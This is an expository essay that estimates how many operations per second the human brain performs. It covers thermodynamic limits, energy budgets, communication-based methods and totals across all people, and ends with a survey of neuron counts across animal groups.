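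The slip makes little difference to Sandberg's argument. He pointed out that the limit is surprisingly close to some estimates of what a brain simulation needs. With 8,000 synapses per neuron, the corrected limit allows each synapse about 8 million erasures per second. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, which is only about seven times smaller. If each of those operations erased several bits, a computer at body temperature could not run the simulation on the brain's power supply.

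### From erased bits to operations

A standard FLOP takes two numbers and outputs one. If the numbers have 8 bits each, at least 8 bits are erased unless the machine saves them. Real circuits erase many more. The most efficient design in one comparison of digital multipliers erases 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith also considers ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to brain cells. Breaking down one molecule releases about 25 kT, enough to erase 36 bits at the Landauer limit.

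| Energy cost of one operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| One ATP molecule | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

As a check on the ATP row, Lennie's figures for the cortex, scaled up to the whole brain, give about 1.3 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do as much as a computer does with one FLOP, which would put the limit at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives less weight to the last row because analog circuits can be far more efficient than digital ones. One analog design multiplies two 8-bit numbers with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000.

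All these figures are limits for a computer that runs on 20 watts and performs standard FLOPs. They limit the FLOPs needed to match a brain only if the brain's operations are similar to FLOPs. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his comparison with bridges. In his example, every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, you can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks you need.

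### Computing without erasing

The argument has a gap, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be worked out from an output of 0. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes logically reversible operations, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, as the only way around Landauer's limit. For example, multiplying two nonzero numbers is reversible if the machine keeps one of them along with the product. A program can save its intermediate results and later run its steps backward to clear them, which takes only modestly more time and memory.

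In principle, the number of erased bits doesn't indicate how hard a problem is. For example, factoring the product of two primes can take an enormous number of FLOPs, but it destroys no information, because multiplying the primes gives back the original number. A brain that computed reversibly could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second without breaking any law of physics.

Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, saves energy only in hardware that wastes almost none. A V100 uses about a billion times the Landauer energy for each FLOP, so avoiding erasures in it would be pointless. The engineer Michael Frank, whose views appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), works on reversible computers and has said elsewhere that they would make today's best devices look crude.

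The brain wastes energy on a similar scale. The ATP that Lennie counted for each spike in the cortex releases about 6 × 10^10 kT. A single ion crossing a neuron's membrane through 110 millivolts dissipates six times the energy needed to erase a bit, according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*. Brains are also warm and noisy, have large components, and rely on molecules diffusing, which always increases entropy. Riedel thought it reasonable to guess that brains lack reversible hardware.

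One reason for caution is that the machinery that assembles proteins in cells works within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, so biology can be very efficient at the molecular scale. Christiano noted another, which is that if evolution had access to reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start. Frank saw no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology, but allowed that some brain processes might come close to it.

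To reach a limit on the FLOP/s needed, Carlsmith assumes that the smallest useful operation in the brain uses at least the energy needed to erase a bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. The evidence for the first assumption is strong. The second is harder to support because, as Carlsmith says in another context, modeling a physical process that uses very little energy can take a great many FLOPs. It is plausible only if most of that physical detail doesn't affect what the brain achieves.

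Jared Kaplan, a physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, called about 10^22 "a very reasonable loose upper bound", according to Open Philanthropy. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, also expected Landauer's principle to give much too high an estimate, though he thought a rigorous calculation would take a large research project. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He bases this mainly on expert opinion, the energy that neurons visibly waste, and the lower results of most other methods, and only slightly on Landauer's principle itself. The same reasoning suggests that matching what a brain does does not require emulating its metabolism and protein states, which would take 10^25 FLOP/s or more.

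### How close is the brain to the limit?

Estimates of the brain's efficiency differ by a factor of more than ten billion because researchers count different things as erased bits. At one extreme, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum energy. It starts from its estimate of the brain's maximum speed, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and assumes that each operation erases 128 bits. Erasing that many bits would take at least 2.4 watts, and the paper assigns 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication. The close match depends on the choice of 128 bits. With 8 bits per operation, the minimum would be 0.15 watts and the brain would use 20 times as much.

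Sandberg reached the opposite conclusion. He used a mathematical study of networks of simple model neurons. Activity in these networks is chaotic, so small differences between two states grow and the network gradually loses information about its starting state, at about one bit per spike. If each of 100 billion neurons spiked once per second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second. At the corrected Landauer energy, this would take at least 3 × 10^-10 watts, nearly 100 billion times less than the brain uses.

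The disagreement between two forum posts depends partly on a similar choice. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for sending signals, given how that wiring is laid out. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes its claims about thermodynamic limits. Even if the first post is right about wiring, this wouldn't put the brain near the Landauer limit, because sending a reliable pulse down a long, leaky fiber takes far more energy than erasing a bit.

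### Where the energy goes

Merkle started from the cost of such a pulse, which is why his upper bound of 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second is about three million times lower than Landauer's. He treated an insulated axon as a row of capacitors that each impulse discharges and the cell then recharges. The insulation has a gap about every millimeter. Merkle estimated that one gap and the stretch of fiber beside it have a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads, and that the voltage driving the sodium ions is 0.11 volts:

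½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimeter

He deliberately assumed small gaps, which lowers the energy per impulse and raises the estimate of the brain's capacity. Thicker fibers and fibers without insulation use more energy. His synapse count gave 10^16 operations per second, and a comparison with the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14. After considering these as well, he settled on 10^13 to 10^16.

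A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which Sandberg reports, includes the synapses. It allows 10^-10 joules for each spike and 10^-14 joules for each synaptic event:

10^11 spikes per second × 10^-10 joules = 10 watts

10^15 synaptic events per second × 10^-14 joules = 10 watts

The total matches the brain's 20 watts partly because Meier assumed a firing rate of one spike per second and the highest of the usual synapse counts. Lennie's figures suggest that the cortex doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to fire that often.

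Merkle counted a spike's arrival at a synapse as an operation. It could instead be counted as the delivery of a message, with computation being what the receiving neuron does with its messages. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the energy this way. They define computation as a neuron combining its noisy inputs, and they count spikes and the other costs of sending signals as communication. They find that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

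The split is sensitive to the inputs. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated twice as much power for computation and a ratio of just over 20. Levy and Calvert's budget also differs from Lennie's, partly because it uses different estimates of the number of synapses and how often a spike crosses one.

If 0.1 watts is right, the cortex's upper limit falls to about 3 × 10^19 erased bits per second. Levy and Calvert also estimate that a neuron uses 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the best physically possible device. At that efficiency, 0.1 watts would support only about 3 × 10^11 bits per second. This figure measures how much information a neuron's output carries about its input. It isn't a count of FLOPs, because a neuron may need many arithmetic steps to produce each bit.

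### Estimating computation from communication

If the brain uses so much energy moving information, its communication may be easier to measure than its computation. Christiano suggested estimating computation from communication, because a good design, whether engineered or evolved, should balance the two. A computer wastes arithmetic capacity if it moves data too slowly to keep its arithmetic units busy, and wastes communication capacity if it can move data faster than those units can use it.

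AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this idea using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure that supercomputer engineers developed because FLOP/s doesn't measure how well a computer moves data. The test, Graph 500, gives a computer a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges. The computer starts at one point, finds every point linked to it, then every point linked to those, and so on until it can reach no more. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

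A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed:

1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer in 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside this range. The group then compared the TEPS scores of eight leading supercomputers with their arithmetic speeds and found a ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, a brain performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure is at the bottom of that range.

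This agreement is only partly independent, because the brain's TEPS score is its number of synaptic events per second, calculated from the same synapse counts and firing rates as the estimates that count synapses. Only the multiplier is new. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event on biological grounds, while this method uses 500 to 600, the ratio found in eight supercomputers.

The test's networks also differ from the brain, with up to 2 × 10^12 points and about 32 links per point, compared with the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons and several thousand links per neuron. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the number of links. The test may even be harder than the brain's task, since the test's links are random and many of the brain's are probably local. But the score leaves out all communication inside neurons, and a spike may carry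 more information than one step of the search.

### Do brains share the computers' ratio?

The ratio of arithmetic to communication varies even among computers. Christiano pointed out that older processors did less arithmetic for each unit of communication. The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The main ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit numbers, but Carlsmith thinks 8 bits are probably enough to imitate a brain. A chip can usually do many more 8-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones.

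One way to test the assumption is to repeat the argument with a different machine and different resources. Carlsmith compares the brain with a V100, using Christiano's rough estimates of how many bytes the brain moves per second over short and long distances. If the brain had a V100's ratio of arithmetic to each resource, its speed would be:

| Resource | Brain | V100 | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
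|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 10^9 bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 20 watts | 300 watts | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^11 bytes per second | 10^12 bytes per second | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 10^14–10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 3 × 10^17–3 × 10^18 |

The results differ by a factor of up to ten million. The brain has far more memory than a V100 but moves less data, so its ratios of computation to memory and of computation to communication can't both match the chip's. The two communication rows, which are closest to the reasoning behind TEPS, give estimates at least a thousand times lower than the TEPS method.

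Brains and chips also use energy differently. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may use about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. Levy and Calvert's ratio of communication to computation energy in the cortex is 35. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because chips are designed to reuse each number they fetch many times, while Levy and Calvert divide up a whole energy budget. But a synapse stores its weight where the signal arrives, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it. A well-balanced chip design would probably be badly balanced for a brain.

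Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these estimates, and the TEPS result deserves no more than the others. It is still useful to treat communication as a separate requirement from arithmetic speed, because, as AI Impacts notes, a computer simulating every connection and spike would have to pass along at least as many signals per second as the brain does.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about 10^9. Here a bit measures how much an action narrows down the possibilities. Choosing one of two equally likely actions conveys one bit, and choosing one of 1,024 conveys ten. A fast typist enters about ten characters per second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second.

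Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight to the endless hyperbole" about the brain's power. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concludes that connecting a brain directly to a computer wouldn't let a person communicate any faster. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a reply on the website of a company that develops brain implants, Angle accepts the bottleneck but puts it at under 50 bits per second. The difference between the two estimates is tiny compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between the information rates of the senses and behavior.

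Neither figure limits the computation inside the brain, because the information in an answer doesn't measure the computation needed to find it. A chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits, even if it has examined millions of positions. The image classifier that Carlsmith used for the visual cortex performs 10^9 FLOP to choose one of 1,000 labels, and that choice conveys about 10 bits. The classifier therefore uses about 10^8 operations per bit of its answer, mostly to find the features that matter in a picture and discard the rest.

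Brains have to extract a few useful bits from everything they sense. A person ducking a flying rock only has to choose between left and right, but must first work out the rock's path from the light reaching both eyes. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles this fast stream of sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behavior. The figure of 10 bits per second measures only the output of the whole process.

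At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 operations per second, the brain would perform 10^15 operations for each bit of behavior. The brain might need all of them, or a better-designed system might produce the same behavior with far fewer. Zheng and Meister consider it an open question why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second.

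## Adding up all human brains

The human total is the per-brain estimate multiplied by the number of people alive, which is known much more precisely. The United Nations projected a population of 8,300,678,395 for July 1, 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which uses a separate American database, gives 8.2 billion for the same month. These population figures differ by about one percent, while serious estimates of a single brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

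| Operations per second per brain | Where the number comes from | Total for 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, from the retina | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's median | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil's functional simulation | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^17 | Top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible | 8.3 × 10^26 |
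| 10^21 | A level Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed | 8.3 × 10^30 |

For the total to be exactly 10^26, each brain would have to perform:

10^26 ÷ (8.3 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second

This figure per brain is slightly more than Kurzweil's 10^16, because he multiplied by ten billion people rather than 8.3 billion. It is toward the top of the plausible range. Carlsmith's best guess, a median of about 10^15, applies to the type of brain model that he thinks fits the evidence best. It gives a total of 8.3 × 10^24, a twelfth of Kurzweil's. He also thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. If he is right, 8.3 × 10^24 is enough to match the brains of everyone alive at those tasks.

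### Kurzweil's later totals

Kurzweil kept the total at 10^26 in his 2005 book. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), he writes that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second, 10^16 times as many as all human brains, which puts the brains at 10^26. Just before that, he writes that a universe "saturated with intelligence" and performing 10^90 calculations per second would be more powerful than the brains by a factor of five trillions multiplied together, or 10^60, which would put the brains at 10^30. The first comparison agrees with the rest of the book, so the second is probably loose wording.

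Kurzweil later lowered the estimate for one brain to 10^14 calculations per second. He gives this figure in an interview with himself about his 2012 book, on How to Create Mind's *About The Author* page. He recalls using a range of 10^14 to 10^16 in 2005, which is hard to reconcile with the epilogue's range of 10^16 to 10^19.

There is less evidence for the figure in Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. *Will our children become cyborgs?*, a blog review by polymath07 (2024), reports that the book uses 10^14 again. This is only one reader's account, but it is consistent with the 2012 figure. In the book's introduction, Kurzweil predicts that people will augment themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", a ratio that doesn't depend on a total.

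Neither the 2012 interview nor the review gives a new total for all human brains. With 10^14 per brain and the same ten billion brains, Kurzweil's total would have fallen to 10^24.

### Why the errors don't cancel

A sum of many rough measurements is often more accurate than any one of them, because some are too high and others too low. Suppose someone estimated the capacity of each of 8.3 billion brains separately, and each estimate had its own independent error of about 20 percent. The error in the total would be tiny:

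20 percent ÷ √(8.3 × 10^9) ≈ 0.0002 percent

Real differences between people cancel in much the same way. Some people have more neurons than others, but this hardly affects a total based on a good average.

The large uncertainties in the per-brain estimate don't average out across the population, because everyone shares them. Nobody knows whether it takes one operation or a hundred to reproduce the effect of a spike at a synapse, but the answer is presumably about the same for everyone. If it is a hundred and the estimate assumes one, both the per-brain estimate and the total for the species are a hundred times too low.

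The total is therefore as uncertain, in orders of magnitude, as the estimate for one brain. The range that Carlsmith considers plausible becomes 8.3 × 10^22 to 8.3 × 10^26 for all brains. Finding out how much of a neuron's behavior a model has to reproduce could narrow this range a great deal, but counting the neurons in more brains would barely help.

### Best guess and expected value

The total also depends on whether the "best" per-brain estimate means the midpoint on a logarithmic scale or the average. If the per-brain number is equally likely to be 10^13 or 10^17, the midpoint is 10^15, but the average is 5 × 10^16, because the smaller number adds almost nothing to the average.

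The same thing happens when the possibilities form a continuous range. Take a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its median at 10^15 and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. This curve is only an illustration, but it is not an unreasonable one, since it puts about 82 percent of the probability between 10^13 and 10^17. If s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, the mean (the expected value) is:

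mean = median × e^((s × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

10^15 × e^((1.5 × 2.303)² ÷ 2) ≈ 10^15 × 390 ≈ 4 × 10^17

Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives a median total of 8.3 × 10^24 and an expected total of about 3 × 10^27. These totals differ by a factor of almost 400, although both summarize the same beliefs about the brain. Kurzweil's 10^26 is between them.

The gap grows quickly with the uncertainty:

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Median per brain | Mean per brain | Expected human total |
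|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 1.5 | 10^15 | 3.9 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^29 |

With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the expected total almost exactly matches Kurzweil's figure. This is a coincidence, because he did not calculate his figure as an average over possibilities.

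The mean is a poor guide to what is likely. On the curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the true per-brain number has only about a 4 percent chance of being at least as high as the mean. Half of the mean comes from values above 1.5 × 10^20, which have a probability of about 1 in 3,600. If the curve stopped at 10^17, the mean would drop from 4 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^15. The mean therefore depends mostly on how much probability someone gives to extreme values, where the evidence is weakest.

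The mean is still the right number for some purposes. If hardware had a fixed price per unit of computing speed, the expected cost of buying enough to match every brain would be proportional to the mean. Judging whether a given amount of hardware is enough requires a probability instead. On the same curve, 10^26 operations per second has about a 76 percent chance of being enough for everyone now alive.

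### All of human history

One can also add up brains over time. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three claims is true. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches technological maturity, or mature civilizations almost never run simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. To show that a mature civilization could afford many of these simulations, he estimated how many operations it would take to simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived:

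100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom counted only the brains because he expected them to require most of the computation. A person's senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, so simulating that input would require little computation by comparison. The simulation could also leave out any detail of the world that nobody would notice.

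Bostrom gave the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the factors multiply to 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about 15 times more. The error does not undermine his argument. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. At that speed, the higher figure would take 15 millionths of a second instead of one millionth, and he had already said that an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference.

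Bostrom's figure is a total number of operations, while Kurzweil's is a rate. Bostrom's assumptions amount to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, which 8.3 billion people live through in about 570 years. That answer is the same whether a brain performs 10^13 operations per second or 10^21, because the per-brain estimate cancels out. Comparing brains with computers is harder because the result depends on that estimate.

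### The world's computers and one brain

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58 percent a year since 1986. They compared this with the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, which they put at 10^17 per second. They described the two numbers as being in the same ballpark, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *technological brain grows* (2011). More exactly, according to Hilbert's website, the computers together matched 64 people in 2007 and one person in 1999.

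The comparison understates the computers' relative power because 10^17 is a maximum for the brain. At the average firing rates that the brain's energy supply can support, about 10^13 to 10^15 impulses reach synapses each second, so the computers of 2007 would have matched between 6,400 and 640,000 people. This still assumes that a computer instruction and the arrival of an impulse are equal amounts of work, which nobody has shown.

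The same data allow a rough check of Kurzweil's starting point. Working back from 2007 at 58 percent growth a year gives about 6.5 × 10^17 instructions per second in 2002. Kurzweil told Edge that year that machines were "millions of times" behind human brains. By his total of 10^26, they were about 150 million times behind.

### What a sum over brains measures

The total of 10^26 operations per second is spread across 8.3 billion separate brains with very slow connections between them. Zheng and Meister found that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second, and slow tongues and fingers aren't the only reason. In a guessing game they use as an example, one player silently thinks of something and the other has 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker was choosing from about a million possibilities at most, or 20 bits. Since the choice takes a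 few seconds, even imagination seems to run at 10 bits per second or less.

At that rate, everyone on Earth together produces:

8.3 × 10^9 people × 10 bits per second ≈ 8 × 10^10 bits per second

All people together can express about 10 gigabytes per second, roughly a thirtieth of the long-distance communication rate of one V100 chip. By Christiano's rough estimate, signals inside a single brain carry about a billion bytes per second over long distances, nearly a billion times as much as that person can express. Writing and broadcasting let one person reach millions of others, but they all receive the same few bits.

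Slow connections between people limit some kinds of work more than others. If eight billion people each had a different photograph to label, they could use almost all their combined capacity. They could not choose a single chess move eight billion times as fast as one person, because the work doesn't divide into that many independent parts and they would have to keep telling one another what they had found. A machine with the same total speed and fast internal connections could do many things that the separate brains could not.

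The sum also includes a great deal of repetition. Every brain keeps its own body upright and recognizes faces for itself, and each child has to learn to speak, although billions of people already know how. All of this counts when estimating the hardware needed to run a separate replacement for every brain. As a measure of how much *different* work humanity does, though, the total is too high by an unknown and probably large factor.

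Leaving out people who are asleep would lower the total by a third, since a person who sleeps eight hours a day is asleep a third of the time. Sleepers' neurons keep firing, but they can't use most of their capacity until they wake. Leaving out infants under one, who can't do an adult's work but may learn faster than anyone, would lower the total by less than two percent. Both changes are small compared with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

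Counting only the time people spend on particular kinds of work makes a much bigger difference. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil claimed machines have the advantage, among others, of always being able to run at peak capacity. People work for only part of the week, and few of them do research. The table below assumes 10^16 operations per second per brain, a 40-hour week, about 3.5 billion workers, and about ten million full-time researchers.

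| Who counts | Average number of brains at any moment | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8.3 × 10^9 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Everyone awake | 5.5 × 10^9 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Everyone at work | 8.3 × 10^8 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Researchers at work | 2.4 × 10^6 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

On these assumptions, research occupies about one part in 3,500 of humanity's total capacity. The relevant figure for comparing AI systems with human researchers is therefore closer to 10^22 than to 10^26. Even that figure includes brain activity unrelated to research, such as maintaining posture.

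## Whether animals change the total

Fish, insects and worms each have few neurons, but they are so numerous that together they have several hundred times as many neurons as all people. Judged by neuron count, including them would raise the total far more than Kurzweil suggested on Edge, where he guessed that counting animals would raise it only slightly. His guess is about right for farm animals, wild mammals and birds alone.

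The human side of the comparison is simple:

8.3 × 10^9 people × 8.6 × 10^10 neurons ≈ 7 × 10^20 neurons

*How many neurons are there?* (Ray 2018), a post on Eukaryote Writes Blog that Paul Christiano commissioned, is the broadest count of animal neurons. For each group of animals, Ray looked for an estimate of the number alive and multiplied it by the neuron count of one typical species. The table uses Ray's figures for vertebrates and crustaceans and newer population counts for ants, other soil arthropods and nematodes.

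| Group | Number alive | Neurons each | Total neurons | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.3 × 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Livestock | 2.5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^8–2 × 10^9 | 10^19 | 0.02 |
| Wild birds | 2–4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^8 | 5–9 × 10^19 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Wild mammals | 10^11–10^12 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19–5 × 10^20 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 2 × 10^11–2 × 10^14 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^18–2 × 10^21 | 0.003–3 |
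| Fish | up to 3 × 10^16 | about 5 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^22–1.5 × 10^23 | 60–200 |
| Krill and copepods | 8 × 10^18 | a few hundred to 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 |
| Ants | 2 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^4–1.5 × 10^5 | 1–3 × 10^21 | 1.4–4 |
| Other larger soil arthropods | 1–5 × 10^17 | 1–2 × 10^5 | 10^22–10^23 | 14–140 |
| Mites and springtails | 0.5–2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^3 | 3 × 10^22–10^23 | 40–160 |
| Soil nematodes | 4–5 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.1–1.5 × 10^23 | 160–210 |

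### Livestock, mammals and birds

Farmers keep about 21 billion chickens and 3.5 billion cows, goats and pigs. A pig has about 2.2 billion neurons, and Ray used the same number for cows and goats. Together, these animals have less than 2 percent as many neurons as all humans. The world's 3 trillion managed honeybees add another half a percent.

For wild birds, Ray took the great tit, a small songbird with 226 million neurons, as typical. Wild mammals are harder to estimate, because nobody has a good count of them and their brains vary widely in size. Ray first used the mouse, since most mammals are probably rodents, but the result clashed with a rough estimate for primates alone, so Ray switched to the rabbit, which has about seven times as many neurons. The wild mammal row could therefore be several times too high.

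Livestock, wild birds and wild mammals together have between 15 and 85 percent as many neurons as humans. If each of their neurons performs as much computation as a human one, including these animals raises Kurzweil's estimate from 10^26 to less than 2 × 10^26, which still counts as "a little bit higher."

### Fish

The fish estimate starts from a survey that used sound instead of nets and put the ocean's fish at about 10 billion tons, most of them living between 200 and 1,000 meters down. Ray assigned a tenth of this weight to species that people catch and estimated the neurons in the rest in two ways. If the rest has the same mix of sizes as the catch, fish have about 4 × 10^22 neurons in all. If the rest consists entirely of bristlemouths, which are about four centimeters long and weigh a third of a gram, there are 2.8 × 10^16 of them. Assuming each has 5 million neurons, like a zebrafish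 of about the same size, the total for all fish rises to 1.5 × 10^23.

Ray had to assume that every fish brain is as densely packed with neurons as a zebrafish's. The total also depends directly on the survey's figure, but even if that figure were ten times too high, fish would still have at least six times as many neurons as people.

### Insects and their relatives

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives the best count of land arthropods. It uses about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that the soil contains 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. More than 95 percent are mites and springtails, tiny wingless relatives of insects. Arthropods that live above ground are larger but add little to the number.

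Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, so Brian Tomasik, a writer on the suffering of wild animals, scaled down the fruit fly's count in proportion to body size and got 5,800. Ray used the same figure for mites. Counts for very small insects show how uncertain this estimate is. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* gives 37,000 neurons for one minute parasitic wasp, while *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) describes a fairy wasp with fewer than 10,000. If mites and springtails had 37,000 neurons each, they would have 3.5 × 10^23 in total, more than any other group in the table. That is probably too many, because these wasps need a lot of visual processing to fly, and soil mites don't fly.

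For the larger soil arthropods, such as beetles and termites, Ray used the fruit fly as a stand-in. Estimates of even the fruit fly's neuron count differ. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced 139,255 neurons through electron microscope images of one female's brain. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, found about 199,000 by grinding up fly brains and counting the nuclei, as Azevedo's group did with human brains. This 40 percent difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of larger arthropods, which Ray's sources suggest make up between 1 and 5 percent of the total.

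Ants have had more attention than other insects. According to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), the first published estimate of the number of ants, 10^15, appeared in a children's book in 1983. Later estimates of 10^16 and 10^17 assumed that ants were 1 or 10 percent of all insects. The figure for all insects came from English soil samples, and the entomologist who calculated it thought it might be off by a factor of a hundred.

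In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Schultheiss and colleagues instead added up samples from 489 studies and estimated that there are 2 × 10^16 ants, plus or minus a quarter. Fayle and Klimes think this is too low. Most researchers sample ants in the treetops by spraying insecticide from the ground and collecting what falls. At one site this yielded 40 ants per square meter, while spraying at every level of the canopy yielded 806. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are 5 × 10^16 ground-dwelling ants alone, with a range of 1 to 9 × 10^16.

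The commonly quoted figure of 250,000 neurons per ant is too high. It would give 2 × 10^16 ants a total of 5 × 10^21 neurons, seven times the human total. In *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021) applied the nucleus-counting method to ants, bees and wasps and concluded that ant brains depart from the general pattern. In *Ant brains*, a post on a blog for ant researchers, Godfrey and Gronenberg give a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells per ant. They say the number is low mainly because ant workers don't fly. The visual centers take up almost half of a fly's brain but only about 2 percent of a typical ant's.

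Ants therefore have 1 to 3 × 10^21 neurons in total, or somewhat fewer if some of the cells aren't neurons. With the full range of Rosenberg's ant numbers, the total could be anywhere from 0.7 to 19 times the human total. According to an EA Forum topic page, ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes each have many more neurons than all wild vertebrates and farmed animals. For ants, this can't be true if Ray's estimate for fish is even roughly right.

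Crustaceans may be the largest gap in the census. Ray counted each krill as having as many neurons as a honeybee and each copepod, a crustacean often only a millimeter long, as having a few hundred. The total for both groups is small. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that marine arthropods, most of them crustaceans, weigh about ten times as much in total as land arthropods. If they have as many neurons per gram as land arthropods, their neurons could outnumber those of every other group in the table.

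### Nematodes

Nematodes, small worms that live in soil, in water and inside other organisms, are the most numerous animals on Earth. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues trained a model on 6,759 soil samples to predict nematode density from climate, vegetation and soil chemistry. They applied it to the whole land surface and estimated that the top 15 centimeters of soil contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, with an error of 15 percent.

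The true uncertainty is probably larger. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) reports an updated set of samples with an average of about 2,700 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil but a median of about 860. A minority of very rich soils therefore contains most of the worms, and the estimated total depends on how well the model locates those soils. The samples also come from several extraction methods, which may recover different numbers of worms. Including deeper soil would increase the count.

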